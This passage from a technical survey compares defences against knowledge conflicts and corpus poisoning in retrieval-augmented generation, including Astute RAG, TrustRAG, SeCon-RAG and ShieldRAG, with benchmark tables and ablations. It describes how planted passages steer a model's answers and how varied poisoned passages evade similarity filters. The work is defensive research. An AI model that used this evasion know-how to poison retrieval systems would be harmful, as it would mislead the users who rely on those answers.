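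On the four benchmarks that FaithfulRAG used, TruthfulRAG averaged 78.8% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 76.5% for FaithfulRAG and 68.6% for ordinary RAG. Removing the entropy filter lowered TruthfulRAG's scores by between 0.2 and 2.9 points, so the benchmark results are weak evidence that the filter detects conflicts well.

A designer with access to the model's internals can look for conflicts using a probe, a small classifier that reads the values the model computes while processing a claim. The probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) labels each retrieved claim as matching or contradicting the model's knowledge. A probe for conflicts has to be trained on examples of conflict, because a general signal of unreliability isn't enough. In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026), probes built to detect invented answers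 were 51.9% accurate at detecting conflicts, about the same as guessing.

### Comparing documents with each other

MADAM-RAG, the system that Wang and colleagues built, has no separate memory answer. Each document dᵢ goes to its own agent, a copy of the same language model, which answers the question q from that document alone. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, reads all the agents' answers and writes a combined answer y with an explanation e. In the next round t, each agent sees these and may revise its own answer:

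rᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = Lᵢ(q, dᵢ, y⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, e⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Giving each agent one document keeps any document from overshadowing the others at the start, much as RobustRAG does. *Architecture Matters* (2026), a comparison of RAG systems under poisoning, gives an example with ten passages, one of them injected, so one agent holds a false passage and nine hold correct ones.

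In the Michael Jordan example, the documents give 1963, 1956 and 1998 as the year of birth. The agents holding 1963 and 1956 keep their answers because the dates refer to different people. The agent holding 1998 can't defend its date, and the aggregator leaves it out. One document supports 1963 for the basketball player and another supports 1998, so it isn't obvious how the debate could settle this from the documents alone. Every agent has the model's parametric knowledge as well as its document, so that knowledge probably influences the outcome, but the system neither records nor controls its influence.

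Wang and colleagues tested the system on RAMDocs, a dataset of 500 ambiguous questions that they built. On average, a question has 2.2 right answers and comes with about 5.5 documents, 1.7 of which are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one. They also tested it on a part of the FaithEval benchmark in which documents disagree but each question has a single right answer.

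| Benchmark | Model | Memory only | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval | Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 27% | 43% |
| FaithEval | Qwen2.5-72B | 26% | 39% | 58% |
| FaithEval | GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 21% | 39% |
| RAMDocs | Llama-3.3-70B | 6% | 33% | 34% |
| RAMDocs | Qwen2.5-72B | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| RAMDocs | GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25% | 28% |

Debate helps a lot when a question has one right answer, but much less when the system must also distinguish false answers from other true ones. Models answering from memory do badly on RAMDocs partly because they tend to give only one answer to an ambiguous question. If the question is about Michael Jordan, a check that accepted only that answer would reject true documents about another person with the same name.

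These scores are for final answers, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure conflict detection separately. The closest figure on RAMDocs is precision, the share of given answers that were correct. With Llama-3.3-70B, precision rose only from 67.4% after one round of debate to 68.6% after three, when nearly a third of the answers were still wrong.

### Memory as a third source

If one passage names Altman and another names Cook, a system that uses only the documents can detect that at least one is wrong, but not which. If the model also answers from its own knowledge, the system can compare three sources.

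| Internal answer | Passage A | Passage B | From the passages alone | With the internal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Altman | Cook | Tie | Memory supports A |
| Altman | Cook | Cook | No conflict | Memory contradicts both |
| Murati | Altman | Cook | Tie | Three different answers |
| "I don't know" | Altman | Cook | Tie | Tie |

When the documents split evenly, the model's memory can break the tie. Suppose that on 100 such questions, memory supports the true answer on 60, the false one on 5, and neither on 35. Following memory where it supports a side and flipping a coin otherwise would give the right answer about 77 or 78 times, compared with 50 for the coin alone. Memory helps here even though it is right on only 60 questions, because when it is wrong it seldom matches the attacker's false answer.

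When every document gives the same false answer, comparing them reveals no conflict. Five MADAM-RAG agents that all answer "Cook" could agree immediately and end the debate. The model's own answer is then the only evidence of a conflict, so this is where the model's memory is most useful for detection. However, detecting the conflict doesn't show whether the model or the documents are right.

Using the model's own knowledge also reduces the number of comparisons. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) point out in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* that 20 retrieved documents make 190 pairs. Comparing each document with a single answer from the model's memory takes only 20 checks.

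### How often detectors are right

A model can give the right answer without detecting the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) therefore scores a model's answer separately from whether the model explicitly flags a disagreement between its memory and the supplied claim. Most studies that measure detection separately look at conflicts between documents, but checking a document against the model's memory requires the same kind of judgement.

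Cattan and colleagues asked models to sort each query's search results into their five categories: no conflict, complementary answers, differing opinions, outdated information and misinformation. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen2.5-72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 35% for always choosing "no conflict". The defence doesn't need all five categories, but it must separate complementary answers from incompatible ones.

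Better detection would probably improve the answers too. When Cattan and colleagues gave models the correct category, the share of responses that handled the disagreement appropriately rose by 24 points on average. When the models predicted the category first, the gain was only 9 points.

Gokul and colleagues tested Claude 3 and Llama 3 models on whole sets of documents into which they had inserted contradictions. The models were usually right when they reported a contradiction, but they missed many. Some contradictions appear only when three documents are read together. In one example, a family always takes a tropical holiday in winter, goes skiing every winter, and takes only one holiday a year. Any two of these statements can be true together, so checking documents in pairs would miss the contradiction. *MAGIC* (2025), another benchmark of conflicts between documents, also found that models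 struggle when detecting a conflict takes several steps of reasoning.

People also find this difficult. Gokul and colleagues recruited two expert annotators, who agreed with each other 74% of the time and identified only 17 of 40 contradictions involving three documents. In *ParamMute* (2025), annotators compared a model's memory with a supplied text, which is closer to the task in the defence. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Most disagreements between annotators and language models on this task concerned partial conflicts.

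The most detailed recent measurements come from *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026), which tested how well GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, judges whether two texts conflict. In the table, precision is the share of reported conflicts that were real, and recall is the share of real conflicts that the model reported.

| Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
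| Claims paired with evidence (FEVER) | 79.4% | 83.1% |
| Simple sentence pairs (SICK) | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Chunks of PDF documents | 95.1% | 78.7% |
| Real contradictions in Wikipedia | – | 67.4% |

The Wikipedia set contained only contradictions, so it has no precision figure. The model found 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that required reasoning. The full system asks the model only about pairs whose vectors are similar enough, which lowered the share of contradictions it would catch to 59.5%. Newer models may do better, but the drop from artificial examples to real ones is a reason to distrust detection scores from simple sentence pairs.

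A strict definition in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Zahweh and colleagues wrote a second prompt that required the same entity, period and attribute, and mutually exclusive values, which is close to the definition of conflict above. With this prompt, the model wrongly reported a conflict in 49% of the neutral pairs in SICK. As they lengthened one passage from one claim to six, recall fell from 86% to 52%, apparently because the prompt led the model to settle on a single pair of claims. With the original, looser prompt, recall stayed near 85%, but precision fell from 92% to 82%.

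The model's confidence scores didn't help either. The system required a score of at least 40%, but every conflict the model reported on FEVER and SICK had a score of at least 85%, so the cut-off never rejected a report.

The errors on PDF chunks matter most for poisoned collections. The model typically missed pairs that were identical apart from one name or number. It identified the difference but classed it as unimportant. Two long passages about OpenAI that differ only in the name of the chief executive would be such a pair. For questions with a short answer, this is a good argument for extracting that answer from each passage before comparing it with memory. The model then compares only "Altman" and "Cook", without the matching text around them that could make the difference seem unimportant.

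## Astute RAG: sorting passages by agreement and choosing a group

Detecting a conflict is useful only if the resolver then follows the better source (premise 4). The best-known resolver that draws on the model's memory is Astute RAG, which Wang, Wan and colleagues designed to cope with poor search results (*ASTUTE RAG*, 2024; published as *Astute RAG* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, 2025). The method turns the model's memory into an extra passage, groups passages that agree with each other, and has the model choose the most reliable group.

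### The algorithm

Write q for the question, M for the model and E = [e₁, …, eₙ] for the retrieved passages.

1. The model writes at most m̂ passages from memory, without seeing E: I = M(q, m̂). The prompt asks for accurate text and tells the model to admit when it doesn't know, so I may contain nothing useful.
2. The system joins the two sets, D₀ = E ⊕ I, and labels every passage as internal or external. S₀ is the list of labels.
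3. The model merges passages that agree into one summary, puts conflicting claims in separate summaries, and sets aside anything irrelevant. Each summary records which passages it came from and their labels. The system can repeat this step, showing the model the original passages and the latest summaries: ⟨Dⱼ₊₁, Sⱼ₊₁⟩ = M(q, ⟨D₀, S₀⟩, ⟨Dⱼ, Sⱼ⟩).
4. The model proposes an answer for each group, states its confidence in each, and picks the best-supported one.

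By default m̂ is 1, and the model carries out steps 3 and 4 in a single reply, so the whole method takes two calls. The documents can't influence the remembered passage, but they can influence how the model interprets it in the second call, when it reads everything together.

In Astute RAG, the model down-weights passages by judging them in text, without assigning numerical weights. A passage loses influence when the model judges it irrelevant or judges another group more convincing. The model can consider how many passages agree, whether memory and documents confirm each other, where each passage came from and how thorough it is, but no rule fixes how much each factor counts. A designer therefore can't make the model's memory count as much as three passages, or prove a guarantee like RobustRAG's. But the method needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial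 models.

Astute RAG also leaves the decision entirely to the model. Zahweh and colleagues contrast this with their own system, which reports the conflict and lets a person resolve it.

### Two worked examples

Wang, Wan and colleagues give the example "Who plays David in Alvin and the Chipmunks?" The answer is Jason Lee, who plays the chipmunks' guardian, Dave Seville. The model, relying on its memory, answered Zachary Levi and wrote a passage in which Levi played Dave in every film. Levi actually played Dave's cousin Toby in the 2009 sequel.

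The model then sorted this passage and ten retrieved ones as follows:

| Group | Passages | Claim | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four retrieved | Jason Lee plays Dave | 95% |
| B | One from memory, one retrieved | Zachary Levi plays Toby, who becomes Dave | 25% |
| C | Five retrieved | Irrelevant to the question | – |

The model chose Lee, saying that several sources supported him and that its own memory conflicted with external sources. So the method can reject a mistaken memory, even one that the model wrote out as a confident passage. Group B is a little worrying, though, because the model merged a retrieved passage about Toby, which may well have been accurate, with the false memory and produced a claim that is wrong about the film. This didn't affect the answer here because the model didn't choose that group.

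A plain vote would also have chosen Lee, by four passages to two. If an attacker had planted the four passages in group A, the pattern of agreement would have been the same, and the model could have output the same reasons for choosing that group.

In another example, the question was who won the Oscar for best actor when *Titanic* was nominated. Plain RAG gave no answer, because most of the retrieved passages were about other things, such as the film's 14 nominations and Walt Disney's record number of Oscars. The model correctly remembered that Jack Nicholson had won for *As Good as It Gets*. One retrieved passage agreed, and the model gave the group containing both a confidence of 100%. No other group contained an answer, so the model only had to use its memory to pick out one useful passage from ten, which is much easier than overruling several false ones.

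Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, give good reason to doubt the confidence figures in these examples. They asked four small open models to state their confidence when answering from retrieved passages, and the average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model. They examined two of the models more closely. When two false passages accompanied a true one, these two models stated about the same confidence as with the true passage alone, but that confidence was a worse guide to whether their answers were right.

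To choose between groups, a resolver mainly has to score the right answer above the wrong one, even if both scores are too high. Liu, Wang and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged between 0.55 and 0.68. This test compared answers to different questions, and larger models may do better, but a designer shouldn't treat confidence scores of 95% and 25% as measurements.

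### The OpenAI question

In the earlier example, two planted passages name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive, two genuine ones name Sam Altman, and the fifth is about an office lease, so voting gives a tie. Astute RAG adds a passage the model writes from memory, which names Altman, and sets aside the passage about the lease. Altman's group now has three passages to Cook's two and is the only one with support from both memory and documents, so the model should choose Altman.

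If there are three planted passages and two honest ones, adding the model's own passage to the honest group makes the groups equal at three each. Altman still has support from both the retrieved passages and the model's own knowledge, so he may well win where an ordinary vote among the retrieved passages would choose Cook.

If all five passages name Cook, only the remembered passage supports Altman. The reasoning from the chipmunk example then favours the attacker, because several sources agree with each other and conflict with the model's memory. The model could still choose Altman if its memory strongly supported him or included the fact that Cook is known for running Apple, but the procedure doesn't require it to. The same reasoning would give the right answer if the five passages were accurate reports of a new appointment.

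Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a fixed rule instead. Where false passages contradict the true one, they want the model to answer roughly as it would with no documents:

f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅)

Here f gives the model's answer and confidence, and P is the set of retrieved passages. Applied to every conflict, this rule would protect the answer "Altman" against five planted passages, but it would also have kept the wrong answer that Zachary Levi played Dave Seville. Astute RAG doesn't decide in advance whether to trust the model's knowledge or the passages, so it depends on the model's judgement each time.

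### How often memory is right

Whether to favour the model's memory or the documents depends on how often each is right when they disagree. Wang, Wan and colleagues measured this using ordinary web searches, with no planted passages, for 1,042 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark. For each question, they searched Google, took the first ten websites they could open, and kept the paragraph from each that matched the search extract.

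Roughly 70% of the passages did not contain the correct answer, as in the estimate that Zhou and colleagues cite. No passage contained the answer for 18% of TriviaQA questions and half of PopQA questions. These figures are approximate because they come from string matching, but they show how little useful text a resolver may have even without an attack.

The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each question with and without the passages. On 19.2% of the questions (about 200), one answer was right and the other wrong. The answer without passages was right in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer with passages was right in 52.6%.

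This is a problem for premise 5, which is that disagreement usually comes from a false passage. In ordinary search, a resolver that always followed memory would be right slightly less than half the time, and one that always followed the documents would do only slightly better.

The split leaves out questions on which both answers were wrong, even if they were different. It also counts retrieval as wrong when irrelevant passages left the model without an answer, as in the *Titanic* example, so 47.4% isn't the share of conflicts caused by a false passage. An attack that planted false passages would make retrieval wrong more often without making memory any worse, so memory would be right in a larger share of conflicts.

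Astute RAG chose the correct answer in about 80% of the conflicts. The published percentages make it possible to work out what that is worth. Claude was right with and without documents on about 473 questions, and wrong both ways on about 369. A resolver that kept all 473 correct answers would have these overall scores, depending on how it handled the 200 conflicts:

| Handling of conflicts | Overall accuracy |
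|---|---|
| Coin toss | 55.0% |
| Right 80% of the time | 60.7% |
| Always right | 64.6% |

Astute RAG's actual score was 61.7%. The extra point suggests that it also correctly answered at least about ten questions that the model got wrong both with and without documents. Wang, Wan and colleagues found gains on those questions, and attribute them to combining partly correct information from the model's own knowledge and the documents.

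The 80% figure doesn't apply to corpus poisoning, which Zhou and colleagues tested later. Poor search results are fairly easy to set aside because they are often irrelevant or wrong in different ways, whereas injected passages are written to be relevant and all support the same false answer. The figure may also be too high for private collections. *Architecture Matters* notes that tests of Astute RAG on public questions are hard to interpret because the model's own knowledge may already include what the collection contains.

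### Accuracy and cost

The table gives the percentage accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with several methods. "Calls" is the number of times the system queries the model for each question.

| Method | Calls | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | PopQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 1 | 47.1 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 29.8 | 54.5 |
| Plain RAG | 1 | 44.4 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 |
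| GenRead | 2 | 42.0 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 34.3 | 53.6 |
| RobustRAG | 11 | 47.8 | 78.1 | 56.3 | 37.1 | 56.5 |
| Universal self-consistency | 4 | 48.1 | 80.2 | 61.5 | 37.6 | 58.7 |
| InstructRAG | 1 | 47.1 | 83.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 | 58.8 |
| Astute RAG, one round | 2 | 52.2 | 84.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 |
| Astute RAG, three rounds | 4 | 53.6 | 84.5 | 62.2 | 44.9 | 62.9 |

Plain RAG scored only one point higher overall than Claude answering from memory, and it made answers worse on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where Claude already knew a lot. In this test, GenRead put a remembered passage in the prompt beside the retrieved ones without sorting them. It scored below plain RAG, so adding a passage from Claude's memory was not enough by itself to improve on retrieval.

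Further tests with Gemini 1.5 Pro give some idea of where the improvement comes from. Plain RAG scored 53.7% overall. Filtering out irrelevant retrieved passages raised this to 54.8%, and adding a passage from the model's memory before filtering raised it to 57.9%. Astute RAG scored 59.2%. Memory plus a relevance filter therefore produced about three-quarters of Astute RAG's gain over plain RAG, and explicitly grouping conflicting claims added the remaining 1.3 points.

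A simpler approach, in which Gemini answered from memory and then reconsidered its answer in light of the documents, came fairly close to Astute RAG, with a score of 57.5%. Compressing the retrieved text first scored only 46.0%, because it often removed useful information and failed to identify errors.

Labeling passages as internal or external made little difference. Accuracy was 59.2% with the labels and 58.6% without, a gap of about six questions. (The 59.2% matches the overall result for Gemini, not Claude.) Labels might still help under attack. Without them, a model given one remembered passage and five injected ones can't identify which passage came from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

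On BioASQ, universal self-consistency, which has the model answer several times from the same passages and then picks the most consistent response, did better than the default version of Astute RAG. It scored 61.5% against 60.1% with Claude (a difference of four questions) and 58.4% against 58.0% with Gemini (one question). These margins are tiny, but it makes sense that Astute RAG's advantage would shrink on this dataset, since retrieval improved Claude's score by nearly eight points and the model's memory had less to add.

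With more rounds of sorting, Astute RAG regained the highest score on BioASQ, reaching 62.2% with Claude for the same number of calls (four). With Gemini, three rounds improved scores on BioASQ and PopQA but lowered them on the other two benchmarks, and the overall score was 59.2%.

Astute RAG needs two model calls, compared with eleven for RobustRAG and one for plain RAG, and it has to write out a passage and a set of groups before the user sees an answer. It also depends on a model that can follow fairly complex instructions, so Wang, Wan and colleagues expect it to work less well with weaker models. They tested it only on questions with short answers.

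### When none of the passages helps

Retrieval helped Claude when at least 20% of the passages contained the correct answer, but Claude did much better without retrieval when almost none did. To test the worst case, Wang, Wan and colleagues gave Claude five unhelpful passages per question from RGB, a benchmark that supplies both helpful and unhelpful passages. Plain RAG scored more than 50 points lower than Claude answering from memory alone. Astute RAG came close to the memory score, while the other retrieval methods scored far lower.

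This is the study's best evidence for keeping a separate internal answer, because that answer stopped bad documents from overriding what the model already knew. The test is still easier than one in which every passage is poisoned, because five injected passages would form a strong rival group, while passages that merely lack the answer may not.

Some models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both date from 2024, still cope badly with useless documents. In *MuninAI* (2026), a system for research groups, plain retrieval lowered accuracy by 21 points for Qwen3.6, 18 for Qwen3.8 and 31 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with no retrieval. Qwen3.6 declined to answer 75% of the time with retrieval and 23% without it. When the relevant document was missing, the Qwen models tended to conclude that the information was unavailable instead of trying to answer from memory. The loss for gpt-oss-20b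 had a different cause, since it stopped without giving a final answer on 162 of 199 questions. These results don't show that Astute RAG would fix the problem in newer models.

### Questions with several right answers

Choosing one group makes sense when only one answer can be right. Wang, Prasad and colleagues, who built MADAM-RAG, compared Astute RAG with putting all the documents in one prompt. They used FaithEval, where each question has one right answer, and AmbigDocs, where questions have several right answers because they ask about an ambiguous name.

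| Model | FaithEval: one prompt | FaithEval: Astute RAG | AmbigDocs: one prompt | AmbigDocs: Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.3% | 37.1% | 54.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% | 44.6% | 41.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% | 34.0% | 51.5% | 15.0% |

Astute RAG helped all three models on FaithEval and hurt all three on AmbigDocs. This is probably because it treats different answers as competing. When asked for Michael Jordan's year of birth, it can correctly put the birth years of two men with that name in separate groups and then discard one. A designer could change the last step to allow several answers, but that would also make the output more likely to include a false one.

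Wang, Prasad and colleagues also increased the number of false documents while holding the true ones fixed. They used 200 questions that each had two right answers, with one document supporting each answer, and added one to three documents that supported a single false answer. This setup is closer to corpus poisoning than ordinary search results are. With Llama-3.3-70B, performance fell by 46% both for Astute RAG and when all the documents went into one prompt. The test required both right answers, which puts a method that chooses one group at a disadvantage from the start, but sorting the passages and adding the model's memory still did not slow the decline.

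## TrustRAG and later defences: using memory against planted documents

In Astute RAG, planted passages that all give the same false answer can outnumber the model's memory. TrustRAG tries to avoid this by removing suspiciously similar passages before it uses the model's memory. In tests, memory provides most of TrustRAG's protection against a single planted passage, but the similarity filter matters more against five.

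### TrustRAG step by step

Zhou and colleagues observed that an attacker who plants several passages for one question usually generates them in the same way, so their vectors lie close together. TrustRAG's first stage looks for such a cluster without using the model's memory:

1. It converts each retrieved passage into a vector.
2. It splits the vectors into two groups using K-means, a standard method that looks for the groups C₁ and C₂ with the smallest total squared distance between each vector x and the average μ of its group: Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖², where the inner sum covers the vectors in group Cⱼ.
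3. It checks how similar the vectors within a group are, with a threshold of 0.85 for cosine similarity.
4. It compares the wording of the passages using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If the overlap is low, with a threshold of 0.25, it keeps the group.

K-means always produces two groups, even when there are no planted documents, so the wording check is important for keeping genuine passages. In tests on Natural Questions without an attack, the filter kept 85% of the genuine passages when it used the check and 53% when it didn't. On MS-MARCO, it kept only 71% even with the check.

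A single planted passage has no near-copies, and the filter deliberately lets it through. The second stage then has to deal with it, in three model calls:

1. The model sees only the question and writes one passage of fewer than 50 words from memory, or says that it doesn't know. The temperature is 0, which makes the model choose its most likely words. Zhou and colleagues avoided sampling several varied passages because they thought this would invite invented facts.
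2. The model reads the memory passage together with the remaining retrieved passages and consolidates them, leaving out anything irrelevant or conflicting.
3. The model receives the consolidated text and, separately, its original memory passage. It assesses whether the outside information is reliable and gives a final answer.

The memory passage therefore reaches the last call intact, even if the documents distorted the consolidation. But the consolidation prompt also includes instructions to drop passages that assert an answer without context or seem to contain commands, so part of this stage's effect doesn't depend on memory.

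Suppose three of five passages name Tim Cook as OpenAI's chief executive and two name Sam Altman. If the three are similar enough, the filter removes them, and the model compares the two remaining passages with its own memory, which agrees with them. If all five name Cook, the filter may remove them all and leave only the model's memory, which gives the right answer here. But five news reports of a real new appointment, all adapted from one press release, might look just as similar, and removing them could leave the model with an outdated answer.

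### What the memory passage adds

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. The table shows the results on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | One planted: accuracy | One planted: ASR | Five planted: accuracy | Five planted: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 26% | 73% | 2% | 98% |
| Similarity filter only | 43% | 50% | 67% | 6% |
| Both stages, no memory passage | 50% | 34% | 75% | 3% |
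| Both stages, no final assessment | 69% | 21% | 78% | 2% |
| No similarity filter | 69% | 18% | 55% | 39% |
| Full TrustRAG | 82% | 9% | 83% | 2% |

With one planted passage, adding the whole second stage raised accuracy from 43% to 82% and cut the attack success rate from 50% to 9%. Without the memory passage, the second stage raised accuracy only to 50% and cut the attack success rate only to 34%. The memory passage therefore accounts for 32 of the 39 points gained in accuracy and 25 of the 41 points cut from the attack success rate.

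The memory passage helped more on benchmarks where the model was more accurate without retrieval. With one planted passage, it added 32 points of accuracy on Natural Questions and 29 on MS-MARCO, where Llama's closed-book accuracy was 70% and 75% respectively. It added 15 points on HotpotQA, where closed-book accuracy was 38%. Three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is what we would expect from premise 1 (that the model holds a correct answer).

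With five planted passages, the memory passage added only 8 points on Natural Questions, and on HotpotQA accuracy was 2 points higher without it. This ablation measures the value of writing the memory down separately, not the value of the model's knowledge as a whole. Without the passage, the model still has that knowledge in its weights and can answer from it once the filter has deleted most of the planted text.

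The version without the similarity filter is the more direct test of premise 4, that the resolver gives more weight to the better source. With five planted passages, it gave the attacker's answer 39% of the time and was 55% accurate, compared with 70% for the same model without documents. Astute RAG, which also has no such filter, did a little better on the same test, giving the attacker's answer 29% of the time with 61% accuracy. Memory prevented many wrong answers in both systems, but the model still followed the planted passages too often.

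With a single planted passage, removing the similarity filter lowered accuracy from 82% to 69%, which is hard to explain because the filter is supposed to do very little in that case. The test used 100 questions, so chance may account for part of the gap.

The full system makes three model calls and took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as plain RAG across the three benchmarks. It scored 82% on Natural Questions with no planted documents, compared with 71% for plain RAG.

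### Where correct answers come from when every passage is planted

If every retrieved passage supports the same false answer, the documents can't supply the correct one, and a system that still answers correctly must draw on the model's own knowledge. Let c be the share of questions the model can answer from memory and r the share of those on which the resolver keeps that answer. Accuracy is then

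A = c · r

and can't exceed c. But TrustRAG scored 83% on Natural Questions with five planted passages, while Llama's closed-book accuracy was 70%. Something else must have contributed, or the closed-book score understates what the model knows.

Part of the explanation is that the retriever didn't return every planted passage. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the planted text, one much easier for the retriever to find than the other. They say they used the harder-to-find version for their main results, and on Natural Questions the retriever returned only 48% of those passages. About half of the text the model received was therefore genuine, although much of it may not have contained the answer.

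HotpotQA gives a cleaner test, because the retriever returned almost 99% of even the harder-to-find planted passages. TrustRAG still scored 67% there with Llama, far above the closed-book score of 38%, and genuine passages can't explain that gap. The model probably recalled more when it wrote a background passage before answering than when it gave only a short reply. The planted text may also have helped by accident. It mentions the right people and places, and some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers, so rejecting the false one leaves the true one.

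Results from models of different sizes also suggest that the correct answers come from the model's memory. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, accuracy was about 55% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 83% with the 8-billion version, while the attack success rate was similarly low for both. The filter could protect the small model from the false answer but couldn't supply the true one. Larger models also reason better, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

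The similarity filter works less well when planted passages vary more in style and reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Mistral-Nemo-12B, another small model. On HotpotQA, half of the varied passages survived the filter, and the attack's success rate rose from 4% with the original passages to 18%. On Natural Questions it rose from 1% to 8%. Zhou and colleagues argue that attackers face a trade-off, because varied passages get past the filter but persuade the model less. The HotpotQA result suggests that this trade-off exists but is not severe.

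### SeCon-RAG

A filter that removes whole clusters can discard useful passages along with false ones. Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, try to reduce this loss by removing a passage only when two separate tests both flag it. One test clusters passages much as TrustRAG does. In the other, a language model extracts a passage's purpose, its entities and the relations between them, then compares this structure with structures from ten documents that a person has checked, using a separate set of ten for each dataset.

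In a second filter, the model checks each remaining passage for consistency with the question, the other retrieved passages and its own knowledge, and the system discards any passage the model labels poisoned, conflicting or irrelevant. This design seems weaker than TrustRAG's separate memory call, because the model appears to consult its knowledge while reading the documents, and documents can distort what a model reports from memory. Checking consistency with the other passages also fails, as voting does, when most of them are planted.

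Even so, the published results are good. With Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, SeCon-RAG compared with TrustRAG and Astute RAG as follows:

| System | No attack: accuracy | One planted: accuracy | One planted: ASR | Five planted: accuracy | Five planted: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astute RAG | 81% | 78% | 8% | 58% | 32% |
| TrustRAG | 84% | 79% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| SeCon-RAG | 90% | 87% | 4% | 88% | 2% |

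Results were worse with Qwen-7B, a smaller model. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 22% of the time against SeCon-RAG, 25% against TrustRAG and 17% against Astute RAG. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, attacks on the Llama versions succeeded 11% of the time against SeCon-RAG and 3% against TrustRAG.

With SeCon-RAG, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 96% of the Natural Questions items correctly, even though five false passages were planted for each question. With plain RAG and no planted passages, it answered only 80% correctly. The false passages can't have added correct information, so the extra correct answers probably came largely from what DeepSeek-R1 already knew.

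In their main ablation, Si and colleagues removed the entire second filter, which uses memory but also compares passages with the question and with each other. With Mistral on HotpotQA and five planted passages, accuracy fell from 74% to 68% and the attack success rate rose from 8% to 56%. Accuracy and attack success without the filter add up to 124%, so either the scoring counted some answers as both correct and false or one of the figures is wrong. The filter seems to matter a great deal, but this result doesn't show how much of its effect comes from memory.

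SeCon-RAG is also slower. On Natural Questions with five planted passages it took 1.06 minutes per batch, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG.

### ShieldRAG: searching again for each candidate answer

Clustering works best when one method produced all the planted passages. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested defences against a mixture of three attack methods, whose passages look less alike. Their own system looks for new evidence about each possible answer before it turns to memory:

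1. It retrieves five passages and drops those with an unusually low or high word overlap with the question.
2. The model answers the question from each remaining passage separately, which gives a set of candidate answers.
3. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question to include that answer, and the system searches the collection again. It excludes the passages that produced the candidates.
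4. The model condenses the new passages into a body of evidence e, leaving out unsupported or conflicting claims.
5. It writes a memory passage h from the question alone.
6. It produces the final answer from the question q, the evidence and the memory passage: y = G(q, e, h), where G is the model.

For the question about OpenAI, the system would search once with Altman in the query and once with Cook. The search for Cook might find genuine pages about Apple, which would give the model a reason to doubt the planted claim. The system doesn't pass the candidate answers themselves to the last step, because that would show the model the attacker's answer again.

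In one example, the question was how many seasons the television series *The O.C.* had. Two planted passages said five, and the other retrieved passages didn't answer it, partly because "OC" also stands for the active ingredient of pepper spray. Plain RAG answered five. ShieldRAG's second search found nothing useful either, but the model's memory passage correctly said four. The system followed the memory passage, since the planted passages were no longer in the prompt to contradict it.

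The second search covers the same poisoned collection, so it may also return planted passages. On Natural Questions, with five planted passages per question, it returned at least one for 58% of the questions when the system excluded the passages from the first search, and for 96% when it didn't.

Wei and colleagues also ran ShieldRAG without the memory passage. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B under mixed attacks, with the attack success rate in brackets.

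| Benchmark | No documents | ShieldRAG, no attack | ShieldRAG, five planted | Five planted, no memory passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 81% | 87% | 77% (5%) | 68% (14%) |
| HotpotQA | 56% | 63% | 57% (14%) | 50% (21%) |
| MS-MARCO | 82% | 90% | 80% (10%) | 73% (16%) |

The memory passage raised accuracy by about 3 points without an attack and by between 7 and 9 points with five planted passages. Wei and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with three different random combinations of planted passages. Accuracy was higher with the memory passage each time, averaging 56% with it and 49% without it.

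TrustRAG did worse under the mixed attack, as Wei and colleagues expected. With five planted passages on Natural Questions, TrustRAG scored 68% with an attack success rate of 13%, while Astute RAG scored 64% with an attack success rate of 20%.

With five planted passages, however, ShieldRAG only roughly matched the model's score without documents. That is still worthwhile, because the system gained 6 to 8 points from documents when the collection was clean, and under heavy attack it lost most of that gain or slightly more than all of it. But it needs nine model calls per question on average and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as plain RAG.

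In another variant, Wei and colleagues removed the new evidence and gave the model only the question, its memory passage and the candidate answers from the first search. With five planted passages, the attack succeeded on 33% of Natural Questions items, 44% of HotpotQA items and 42% of MS-MARCO items, close to the 39% for TrustRAG without its similarity filter. A written memory passage is clearly not enough by itself when the rest of the prompt supports the attacker's answer.

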